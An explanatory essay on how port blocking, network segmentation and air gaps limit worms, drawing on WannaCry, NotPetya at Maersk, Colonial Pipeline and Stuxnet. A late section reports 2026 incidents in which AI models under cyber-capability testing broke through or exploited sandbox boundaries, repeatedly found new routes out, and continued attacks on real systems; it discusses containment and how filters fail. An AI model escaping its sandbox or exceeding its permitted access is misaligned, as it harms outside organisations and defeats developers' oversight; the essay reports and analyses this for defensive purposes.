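A security researcher stopped most of WannaCry's damage on the first evening by registering a web domain that nobody owned. The worm tried to contact this domain before doing anything else, and shut itself down if it got an answer. Once the domain was registered, newly infected machines that could reach it no longer locked their users out. A hospital that cut its internet connection but left an infected machine connected to others inside would have lost the protection of this kill switch.

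At least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, reported disruption. Only 34 of them counted as infected. The National Audit Office gives three reasons for the disruption at the other 46:

- Some shut down computers or isolated them from the trust's network as a precaution.
- Some relied on data or systems shared with an infected trust that had shut down.
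- Some disconnected from N3.

It does not give the number of trusts in each group, so it would be wrong to blame all 46 cases on precautionary disconnection. A few of these trusts also had a small number of infected machines but never reported being infected.

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared hospital records from infected and non-infected trusts:

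| Measure | Change at infected trusts in the week of the attack |
|---|---|
| All admissions | −6% |
| Emergency admissions | −4% |
| Planned admissions | −9% |
| Emergency department attendances | −6% |
| Outpatient cancellations | +50% |

They value the lost activity at £5.9 million (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). They found no change in deaths in emergency departments, but call this a crude measure of harm. It would not capture delays to cancer referrals, for example. The NHS cancelled at least 139 urgent appointments for suspected cancer.

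The £5.9 million does not include the cost of precautionary disconnection. If anything, the method obscures that cost, because the comparison group presumably includes trusts that disconnected without being infected. Disconnection probably reduced admissions only slightly, though. Across all trusts, infected or not, admissions that week were almost exactly normal, and the confidence interval makes a fall of more than about 2% unlikely. But admissions don't measure all the disruption. Staff at disconnected trusts had to work with pen and paper, and some could not receive test results.

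Disconnecting was a reasonable choice for a trust that did not know whether it had patched everything. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. But some trusts also shut down their email, which WannaCry did not use to spread across the NHS, so they could not receive advice from national bodies. Staff communicated through WhatsApp on their own phones instead. Blocking port 445 at the edge of a trust's network would have kept the worm out without cutting off email.

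### Should providers block ports for everyone?

The usual objection to port blocking is that it also stops legitimate traffic. William Devine's *Cable & Wireless, Verio and/or Level 3 port blocking?* (2003) describes an American client of his who suddenly could not reach an email server in Britain. The client used Microsoft Exchange, which relied on some of the ports providers were blocking. Devine could not tell which company along the route was responsible, so he asked three of them on a public mailing list.

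Defenders reply that few customers notice, but complaints undercount the harm. One provider said in *ISP port blocking practice* that only 0.0008% of its users had raised concerns in three years, and none of them had left. Segal received just one complaint, from someone selling Exchange mailboxes, and solved it by exempting that customer's addresses. However, someone whose program stops working may blame the program, and a company further along the route, as in Devine's case, has no relationship with the person affected.

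Another objection is that blocks outlast their purpose. Kristoff monitored about 300 systems for several weeks before Slammer's twentieth anniversary and received no copies of the worm, but some networks were still blocking port 1434. Blocking it can break other services, because computers also receive replies on temporary port numbers, which can include 1434. An ordinary DNS query that Kristoff sent to a server at Northwestern University worked from port 1433 but failed from port 1434.

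A permanent block may also prevent uses that nobody has invented yet. When another operator said he could not imagine legitimate traffic on port 135, Matthew Kaufman (2003) answered that people could have said the same of port 80 in 1985, before the web existed. Providers can also have commercial motives for blocking. *The Internet Is Not a Big Truck* (Beverly, Bauer and Berger, 2007) mentions a US provider that blocked a competing telephone service until the regulator ordered it to stop.

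WannaCry is the best argument for keeping some blocks. It spread through another serious flaw in Windows file sharing, years after Blaster, and few people need to share files this way across the open internet. A permanent block on port 445, which file sharing uses, is therefore much easier to defend than one on port 1434, where a filter has had little use since Slammer disappeared.

Worm writers can also get around blocks by finding another route to the same flaw. Changing the port number alone doesn't work, because the attack has to arrive where the vulnerable program is listening. CERT/CC (2003), a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned that access through ports 139 and 445 might also matter for Blaster, so blocking port 135 alone was not necessarily enough. A worm writer can also choose a flaw in a service that providers need to keep open, as Code Red's did by attacking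 web servers.

Many operators also thought that securing computers was not their job. Justin Shore, quoted in Donelan's *Any actual data to back up blocking Netbios ports?* (2003), argued that filtering cost a provider less than dealing with infected customers. Donelan reasonably asked for data in response, since operators on both sides relied mostly on experience from their own networks.

Some measures are less drastic than blocking a port. After Slammer, Kristoff encouraged his university to limit how much traffic of the type Slammer used could leave each part of the network. A typical limit was a tenth of the connection's capacity, which was more than ordinary programs ever needed. An infected machine could still spread the worm, but it could no longer overwhelm the network, and it was easy to find because it reached the limit. Bates suggested letting individual customers opt out of port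 filtering, but his own equipment could not do this.

In 2004, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, blocking ports on the computer itself. The firewall also protects a computer from others behind the same provider's filter, and the owner can open a port when a program needs it. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reported that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day in 2005, but rarely found it on computers with the update. A provider's filter can protect people who never install updates, so providers have good reason to block the riskiest ports by default and let customers who need them opt out.

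## Does dividing a network limit what a worm can reach?

A port block at a provider's edge can't stop a worm from spreading between the machines behind it. Network segmentation puts filters inside the network as well, so a worm in one part can't freely reach the rest. In principle this greatly reduces the damage, as long as the parts don't share administrator passwords. The shipping company Maersk had little segmentation in 2017, and the NotPetya worm spread through its whole network in seven minutes. Direct evidence that segmentation works is much harder to find.

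### Zones, allow-lists and passwords

In a flat network, any machine can send data to any other. A divided network might have one zone for office computers, one for payments and one for each factory. The firewalls between zones permit only the connections on an allow-list, whereas a port block permits every connection except the forbidden ones.

A worm can spread between the zones of a divided network if it steals the password to an administrator account that covers all of them. Most large companies manage their Windows accounts through domain controllers, servers that decide who may log in to which machines, and a domain administrator can control nearly all of those machines. Firewalls can't distinguish a worm using an administrator's password from the administrator, so the worm can follow any route they leave open for administrators. Each zone therefore needs its own administrator accounts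 as well as its own firewall.

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and a worm infects every machine in any zone it enters. In a flat network, which has only one zone, the worm infects all 1,000. Now suppose the company divides the machines into ten zones of 100, and each infected zone has a 10% chance of infecting each of the others. The first zone infects 0.9 others on average, so the worm spreads between zones like an outbreak with R slightly below 1. The table gives the results for this case and for a tighter and a leakier division.

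| Chance of infecting each other zone | Zones infected directly by the first | Average machines lost | Chance that only the first zone is lost | Chance that all ten are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 170 | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 300 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 680 | 13% | 22% |

The calculation assumes that each border is a separate risk, which is false if one password opens all of them. Suppose the worm has a 10% chance of stealing that password and no other way to cross a border. The average loss is then only 190 machines, but the company has a 10% chance of losing every machine.

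### NotPetya at Maersk

NotPetya was meant to destroy data, though it looked like ransomware. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work, reports that Ukraine, the United States and Britain have officially attributed it to Russia, and that 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about 80% of Ukrainian businesses, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021). An allow-list would normally let such an update through, because it came from a supplier the company trusted.

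Once inside a company, NotPetya could spread through the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used a month earlier. It could also collect passwords from an infected machine and use them to log in to others, including machines patched against that flaw.

Maersk's Ukrainian office installed the update on 22 June 2017, and the worm became active on 27 June. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that Maersk had patched the flaw, but that a domain administrator had logged on to the Ukrainian server the day before the attack. The first password the worm stole therefore gave it access to nearly everything. It infected 55,000 user machines and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, and by then there were almost no machines left to infect. If the growth was exponential, infections doubled about every 26 seconds.

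Maersk's patching may have been less complete than Banks suggested. Steinberg and colleagues report that some servers had been running Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and that the company's IT executives had raised concerns about patching and "insufficient network segmentation". Staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign of the global network, but the company never carried it out, and the executives' bonuses did not depend on it.

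Steinberg and colleagues say staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network. Banks said it took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. By either estimate, the worm had finished spreading long before staff finished disconnecting the network, so only divisions that already existed could have limited it.

### The server that was switched off

After the NotPetya attack, Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Cranes and gates stopped working properly at 17 of its 76 port terminals. Employees took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email. Even so, cargo volume fell by only about 20%, according to Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*.

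Maersk staff found backups of most individual servers but none of the domain controllers, and without those they could not easily restore the rest. The company had about 150 domain controllers, each able to restore the others, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once.

One server survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so a Ghanaian employee flew to Nigeria and handed the drive to a colleague, who took it to Britain. Banks says the server was in Lagos, as does Andy Powell, who later became Maersk's security chief, in Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Both accounts include Nigeria, which may explain the confusion. Banks estimates that the drive saved up to four weeks.

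Within three days, Maersk had retrieved the drive and designed a stronger version of Windows for its machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. The main rebuild took ten days. Full recovery took nearly two months by one account and three months by another.

The surviving server is the clearest evidence from Maersk that separation protects a machine, but it was separated by accident and does not show how much a planned division would have saved. Steinberg and colleagues argue that segmentation would have greatly limited the damage. Banks considers passwords more important. At a previous employer, staff had no permanent administrator rights and had to request them for a limited time. He guesses that with the same rule at Maersk, the worm would have reached 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000.

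His guess is plausible, but he did not say how he reached it. Firewalls between countries might also have stopped the worm, even after it stole the password, if they had blocked the connections it used to log in. Since neither measure was in place, we can't tell from this case which would have helped more.

Maersk later installed software that disconnects suspicious machines automatically. When Bad Rabbit, a relative of NotPetya, infected an employee's computer in Russia, it reached no other machine at the company. Banks credited the software, according to Computer Weekly, though he admitted that the two attacks were not identical.

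### Counting the losses

Maersk said in 2017 that the attack had reduced its profit by $250–300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*. Banks put the cost at $350 million in 2019 and at $700 million in 2025. The $700 million figure excludes lost revenue, so it can't be the same estimate with more items added, and nothing published explains the difference.

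Steinberg and colleagues give losses of $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx and nearly $190 million for the snack producer Mondelez. Merck reported about $260 million in lost sales for 2017. It also borrowed doses of its Gardasil 9 vaccine from a US government stockpile, which reduced its recorded sales by about another $240 million in one quarter. Merck borrowed the doses partly because the attack had stopped production and partly because demand for the vaccine was high, so not all of the reduction was due to the worm.

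The usual estimate of the worldwide loss is $10 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, traces it to a White House estimate that became standard after the press repeated it. He considers it the most credible figure, though he once gave an offhand estimate of $8 billion. The total would be a poor basis for valuing segmentation, because nobody knows how much of the loss better-divided networks would have prevented.

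### Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline

Factory and pipeline operators usually try to separate their control systems from the office network, because these systems operate physical equipment and a failure can injure people. The control systems also often run on old computers that are hard to patch.

On 19 March 2019, attackers released ransomware inside Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. They had got in months earlier through an infected email attachment from a real customer. They had since taken over the company's domain controllers, which they used to distribute the ransomware, LockerGoga, to thousands of machines in many countries. LockerGoga did not spread by itself as a worm does.

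Hydro disconnected its plants from one another and from the office network, and put up paper notices telling employees not to connect their computers. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The plants that press aluminium into shapes depended more on computerised orders, and their output fell to about half of normal in the first week. The company refused to pay the ransom and lost around $70 million. Separation and manual work appear to have protected the most dangerous processes, but not production that needed data from the office.

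Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In 2021, criminals entered its office network through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. An employee found a ransom note early on 7 May, and the company shut down the entire pipeline within about an hour. The pipeline restarted five days later. By then, many filling stations in the south-east had run out of fuel.

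Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's control systems. Dividing the network may therefore have kept them out, but on the morning of 7 May the company didn't know whether they had got in. Its chief executive told Congress that he had shut down the pipeline to contain the attack and keep it out of the control systems. The attack had also disabled billing, and some reports suggested that worry about charging customers contributed to the decision.

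Dividing a network helps less in an emergency if operators can't quickly check whether the division has held. If they can't rule out that an attacker has crossed it, they may have to stop the equipment anyway. Hydro could switch to manual work at many sites, while Colonial stopped everything until it had checked.

### How good is the evidence?

The attacks on Maersk, Hydro and Colonial are well known because they were disasters. A worm that infects 50 machines in one zone and stops there seldom becomes a case study, so published incidents underrepresent successful segmentation. Published accounts also rely heavily on executives, who may prefer to blame a missing product or an unlucky login rather than their own decisions.

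Insurers could correct for some of this, because they have records of companies that never made a claim. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies of which security measures reduce harm, including several based on insurance claims, but reports no result for segmentation. Many of the studies scanned companies' networks from outside, which can't reveal how the networks are divided inside, so the lack of a result is not evidence that segmentation fails.

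The closest results concern related measures. In one study by the insurance broker Marsh, companies that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off unnecessary services, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Companies that controlled administrator accounts were 2.92 times less likely to make one, the second-largest effect of the eleven measures. This fits Banks's view, but Marsh compared one measure at a time, and a company that manages its administrator accounts carefully is probably careful about many other things. Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, an insurer whose claims report is among the studies they review.

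Simulations avoid this problem but need assumptions about attackers. Woods and Seymour discuss a study that tested a British security scheme on four invented company networks, using 200 randomly chosen flaws. The scheme's measures at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that could have affected the companies. However, real attackers don't choose flaws at random, and the study assumed that companies install every patch on time, which real ones don't. The ten-zone example above has a similar weakness, since its results depend almost entirely on the 10% chance, which nobody has measured in a real company.

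Vendors have run some of the few direct tests. Illumio, which sells segmentation software, paid the security firm Bishop Fox to measure how well its product limited an intruder's movement. Bishop Fox's *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* describes a test that began in March 2020. Illumio says that the test had four rounds, including one without segmentation, and that nobody was defending the network. The round without segmentation provides a comparison, which makes the test better evidence than a testimonial. But the testers were people looking for two valuable machines, which is a different task from infecting as many machines as possible. Illumio also had an interest in the result.

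Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 30 security professionals about 20 types of measure. Most respondents rated all 20 effective. Seven put control of administrator privileges among the most effective. Five put boundary defences among the least effective, more than for any other measure. The numbers are small, and boundary defences include the outer firewall as well as any inner ones.

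The case for segmentation therefore rests mostly on how worms work, since a worm can't infect a machine it can't contact. We don't need a trial to establish that, but a trial would show how often network divisions in real companies still block contact years after they were designed.

### Why divisions wear away

Companies add exceptions so that an engineer can repair a machine from home, a supplier can read its sensors, or a manager can see production figures on an office screen. Each exception opens another route through the firewall. Exceptions tend to accumulate because the person who asked for a route will notice if it closes, but nobody notices if it stays open after the need has passed.

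In the ten-zone example, doubling the chance of crossing each border from 10% to 20% more than doubles the average loss, from about 300 machines to 680, because each infected zone now infects more than one other on average. A company could add exceptions for years with little apparent harm before it passed that point. An attacker, or conceivably a worm guided by an AI model, could also search for the forgotten routes, which Slammer could not do because it was a single fixed packet.

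Backup systems, update servers and monitoring tools are useful because they reach every zone of a network, so an intruder who controls one can also reach every zone. Domain controllers are the most dangerous case. In a review of the 2017 attacks, the Council on Foreign Relations advised companies not to rely on a single global domain controller or to fully integrate a newly bought Ukrainian business into their network. But administrators save time by using one account everywhere, and a company that buys another usually wants to combine their systems.

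Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that industrial systems are becoming more connected, although their designers often planned for safety and reliability, not cyberattacks.

### What official guidance asks for

In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* for federal agencies. Under zero trust, a machine gets no special access merely because it is inside the network. Microsegmentation applies this by dividing the network into much smaller groups of machines. CISA expects it to limit an intruder's movement and make each group easier to monitor. Smaller groups also mean many more rules to maintain, so a company that can't keep ten zones properly separated may do no better with a thousand.

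The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led a group of national agencies that published eight principles for industrial systems in January 2026. They include hardening the boundary, limiting the effect of a compromise, logging all connections and preparing an isolation plan. *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, describes them as goals rather than minimum requirements, so an operator can adopt the guidance long before meeting the goals.

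Having an isolation plan is the principle most relevant to Colonial's problem. To be useful, the plan has to state which connections staff will cut, who can order the cut, and which equipment can run safely afterwards. It also has to give staff a way to check that the control systems are clean while the office network is down. An operator can find most forgotten dependencies by cutting the connections on a quiet day and seeing what stops working.

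## How are air gaps crossed, and what do they still achieve?

People on either side of an air gap still need to exchange files, updates and equipment, and attackers have crossed air gaps by hiding malware in what those people carry. This takes far more effort than attacking a connected machine, and a worm that spreads only over networks can't cross an air gap at all. In 2026, AI models broke into outside systems during several security tests, but no model crossed an air gap in any of the cases whose details are public.

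### Stuxnet at Natanz

The plant at Natanz, in central Iran, enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. Small industrial computers controlled the centrifuges. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explains that engineers often program such controllers from Windows computers with no connection to the internet or even to the site's own network.

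Stuxnet was a worm built to find those Windows computers and change the instructions they gave the controllers, so that the centrifuges would break while the operators saw normal readings. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. A security company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010, when it was at least a year old. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues later found a version that was in circulation by November 2007, which they described in *Stuxnet 0.5*.

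Falliere and his colleagues at the security company Symantec suggested that a contractor or an insider had brought the worm in, perhaps unknowingly, and that a removable drive had carried it over the last step to the isolated computers. They labelled this scenario speculation, but they had unusually good evidence about where the worm started, because each copy of Stuxnet contained a list of the machines it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, they traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers targeted one of the five organisations three times, and at another, the same drive infected three computers.

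Langner, a German control-systems specialist who had published much of the early analysis of Stuxnet's attack code, found this pattern plausible but could not verify it without access to Symantec's data (Langner, 2011). In 2014, the security company Kaspersky identified the five organisations as Iranian industrial companies, several of which worked on control systems. The attackers had apparently infected businesses whose staff or equipment might later enter the plant.

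Journalists have since reported that the earliest version of the worm took a more direct route. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had got it into Natanz in 2007, and that the attackers turned to contractors after he lost access. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* named a different man in 2024. These accounts rely largely on anonymous officials and don't fully agree, but in all of them someone with a reason to be at the plant carried the worm across the air gap.

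### How much damage did it do?

The most quoted estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. In December 2010, it suggested that in late 2009 or early 2010 Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges then installed. It based the estimate on reports by international inspectors, who had seen Iran take an unusual number out of service. Iran's president had already acknowledged a problem with a limited number of centrifuges.

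But Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often broke anyway, and the inspectors did not record why Iran removed each machine. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence for serious damage was weak, and that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attack. Langner, by contrast, told the *Jerusalem Post* in 2010 that the worm had set the nuclear programme back by two years.

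Barzashka's point about growing capacity doesn't rule out the loss of 1,000 centrifuges, because Iran was installing and running others at the same time. But it does make it hard to believe that broken centrifuges alone caused a two-year delay. Most of the delay would have to come from engineers stopping work to look for a fault they could not find, and nobody outside Iran has been able to measure how much time they lost.

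### How Stuxnet spread beyond Iran

Stuxnet also infected many computers that its makers were not targeting. By 29 September 2010, Falliere and colleagues had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 60% of them in Iran, and infected addresses in more than 155 countries. They counted machines that contacted the attackers' servers, so they would have missed any behind a working air gap. The number of newly infected addresses in Iran dropped to zero on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked connections to those servers. The block would have hidden infections from the count without stopping the worm, which did not need the servers to spread.

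The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop. The infection histories suggest a simpler explanation, that the worm started in companies outside the plant and, on its way in, spread to others they worked with. If so, its presence in 155 countries doesn't show that it escaped from Natanz. But only about an eighth of the infections, 12,000, have a known history, so some copies may have come from the plant.

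The worm's makers seem to have tried to limit its spread. A copy on a removable drive deleted itself after infecting three machines. But they could not know which contractor's drive would reach the plant, so tighter limits on spread would have made the worm less likely to get there.

### What the gap cost the attackers

Because the target computers could not receive instructions from outside, the attackers had to build everything the sabotage required into the worm. They also needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment to test on. The worm used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet patched, and the attackers stole signing keys that made their software appear to come from two legitimate companies. Falliere and colleagues estimated that the work had taken five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers, about six months. That estimate now looks too low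 for the whole campaign, because McDonald and colleagues found signs that development had begun by November 2005, more than three years before the main attacks.

Delivery was also slow. On average, 19 days passed between a version's completion and its first infection, which was at only one of the five companies. Slammer, by comparison, infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

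The air gap at Natanz therefore did not keep out two determined states, but it meant that only an attacker with several years, a large budget and good intelligence about the plant had much chance of success.

### Seventeen sets of malware

Stuxnet is the most famous malware to have crossed an air gap. In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET reviewed every publicly reported set of malware designed to attack isolated networks. It found 17 from the previous 15 years, including Stuxnet, and four of them had become public in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to cross the gap. Unlike Stuxnet, almost all were for spying.

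Spying is harder than sabotage in one respect, because the stolen files have to get back to the attacker. In a typical case, malware on an ordinary office computer copies itself to a drive. Someone plugs the drive into the isolated computer, where the malware copies files onto it. When someone later plugs the drive into a connected computer, that computer sends the files to the attacker. The attacker depends on people repeatedly carrying the drive between connected and isolated computers, and can't make them do it sooner.

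Attackers can still cross air gaps with USB drives. In 2024, ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had stolen files from isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and from a European government body between 2022 and 2024. The group had built two different sets of tools within five years, both of which relied on USB drives.

In 2008, a worm called agent.btz got into the US military's classified networks, which are separate from the internet, after someone plugged an infected drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The Pentagon banned removable drives that November but allowed some again in early 2010, because units in the field with poor connections needed a way to move data.

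ESET could count only malware that someone had found and reported. Investigators know to look at drives, so a less familiar method could have escaped notice. But it would be surprising if 17 sets of malware, built by several states, all used drives when a much better method was available.

### Signals from a sealed computer

An isolated computer can also leak data without any drive. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have made computers transmit data through fan noise, heat, flickering lights and faint radio waves. ESET found no real attack that used such a channel.

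These experiments start with malware already on the isolated computer, so they show only how to get data out. (Spies have long been able to read a screen's radio emissions from nearby without infecting anything, but they can't use those emissions to put a program on the computer.) The attacker also needs a receiver within range, usually a few metres, and the data leaks slowly. One of Guri's faster methods, from 2024, leaks about 1,000 bits a second, which is fast enough to steal a password but too slow for most large files, since a gigabyte would take three months.

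### Worms that cross by accident

An air gap works best against worms that spread only over networks. Slammer and WannaCry could not have infected a machine with no network connection to the outside. But it is hard to be sure that a network is isolated. In January 2003, Slammer got into a network that staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio believed was protected. It entered through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall, and it disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down for repairs.

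Worms that also copy themselves to removable drives can cross an air gap even when nobody is targeting it. In 2016, the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found two common pieces of malware, Conficker and Ramnit, on a computer used with its fuel-handling equipment, and on 18 removable drives elsewhere on the site. The operator reported no harm. The computer had no internet connection, so the malware could not receive instructions or send anything out, which made the infection nearly useless to whoever wrote the malware.

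The arithmetic is the same as for infected travellers at a closed border. Suppose a site accepts 20 drives a week, and one in 1,000 carries malware that could infect its machines. It would have about one infection a year on average, and a 35% chance of having none in a given year. If it accepts two drives a week, that chance rises to 90%. Scanning drives on a separate computer first also helps, although a scanner would probably not have detected Stuxnet before June 2010. Keeping track of every drive is tedious, and staff have the same reasons to make exceptions as they do in a divided network.

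### AI tests that reached the internet

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can break into computers. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do and reach. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. These incidents are easy to confuse, but the model broke through a boundary in only some of them, because the others had no boundary in place.

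| Model under test | State of the boundary | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Breached | OpenAI's own research systems; Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Breached | Test answers on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Four of Anthropic's Claude models | Never there | Systems of several outside organisations |
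| Meta's Muse Spark | Apparently never there | One company |
| Google's Gemini | Unclear | Three companies |
| Claude Mythos 5, tested by the UK AI Security Institute | Internet access given on purpose | Systems on the live internet |

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but models could install software through an internal service that had limited access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models had used this service to reach the internet by 26 May. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the models had found another way through. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the activity only after an alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning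 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The models got out through a service that somebody had connected so that work could go on, which was the same weakness as at Natanz. Unlike an air gap, the sandbox still allowed filtered contact with the outside, and the models could probe the filter thousands of times without waiting for anyone to carry a drive.

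The machines used in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they were not. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third. Axios later corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make clear that the models had not "escaped".

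Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. So it had run some tests on connected machines for at least six months while believing they were isolated. Like the staff at Davis-Besse, it had relied on a barrier that nobody had properly checked.

Meta's case seems similar. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, attributes it to the same sort of testing error, while Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* says the model accessed the internet on its own. Both can be true if the connection was open and nobody told the model to use it. Infocom also reports the Moonshot case. Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test of its abilities, according to Global News, but we can't tell from that alone whether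 the model broke through a barrier. The UK AI Security Institute's case differs from all of these because the failure was in what the model did with its access. The testers had deliberately connected it, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

### Were the sandboxes simply lax?

Some security specialists think that describing these events as AI "going rogue" lets the companies off too lightly. Hürriyet Daily News quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who called the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax" and said the agents had done what they were trained to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face hack negligence.

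This is hard to dispute for Anthropic's incidents, since the company believes that none of them would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. It is at least partly right for OpenAI's, since the sandbox depended on a connected service and the company missed warnings for weeks.

The models' behaviour matters too. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, in which a model pursues something its developers don't want. It has since changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original test and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model generally continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. OpenAI also concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior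 that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Both companies have some interest in this explanation, because a novel problem with AI is less embarrassing than an unchecked connection. Still, Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that telling a model it is offline is no substitute for disconnecting it.

Both explanations support disconnecting the machines used for tests. If the sandboxes were carelessly built, disconnection would have prevented the harm. If the models are also willing to push through barriers, there is more reason to disconnect the machines. The disagreement matters more for tests that need a connection, because it affects how far developers can trust a better filter. OpenAI's experience is not encouraging, because its models found a new way out as soon as the company had rebuilt the old one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, making computer security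 strong enough for robust containment will probably take years.

### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, a group of computer scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. It asks organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models to adopt strong containment immediately and to air-gap such models by default at first. It also asks for an international body to set standards for containment that allows more access than an air gap. Organisations would report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. The letter takes no side on whether alignment or security was to blame and calls for work on both.

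An early copy of the letter had 420 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, and Infocom counted 499 by 19 October, including Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign. The Standard's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures. His view is largely compatible with the letter's first request, since disconnecting a test machine is an engineering fix.

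Governments and companies have said little in response. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient for risks from rogue AI, but that was a few days before the letter appeared. No large developer seems to have answered it directly. In August, OpenAI had already promised more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents sandboxes during research as one layer of defence alongside alignment, monitoring and blocking safeguards. A sandbox is not necessarily offline, so this falls short of the default that the scientists asked for.

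The letter does not define "cyber-capable", a description that could now cover most leading models. It also applies the default to organisations that deploy models, although a company can't offer an online service from a machine with no connection. The demand is much more practical for tests of hacking ability, because a developer can build the targets inside the sealed environment.

Even there, containment by air gap is harder than at Natanz, because the program to be contained starts on the inside. Guri's signal leaks require malware on the isolated computer, and a model is already there, so they are a less remote concern, though the model would still need a receiver listening nearby. Researchers also have to bring the results out. A file written by a model can carry malicious code across the gap, as a contractor's drive did, unless researchers restrict the results to simple formats and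 open them on another isolated machine.

Developers can at least verify an air gap more easily than a filter. An engineer would have had to rule out every flaw in a complicated service to trust OpenAI's sandbox, whereas someone could have found the mistake in Anthropic's tests just by trying to reach a public website from the test machine before the tests began.

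## What does disconnection cost?

The cost of a disconnection is the loss it adds to what the threat would have caused anyway. In spring 2020, legal orders caused only about a tenth of the fall in visits to American businesses. Most customers stayed away because they were afraid of the virus. In China, by contrast, closing a city for a month seems to have cost it about half of that month's income. For computer networks, hardly anyone has measured the added loss, and published totals usually combine it with the losses from the threat itself.

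### The order or the virus?

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compared neighbouring American counties and estimated that a stay-at-home order cut visits by about 7%. A simpler comparison of visits with and without an order had suggested a cut of about half, because orders came in when people were already frightened.

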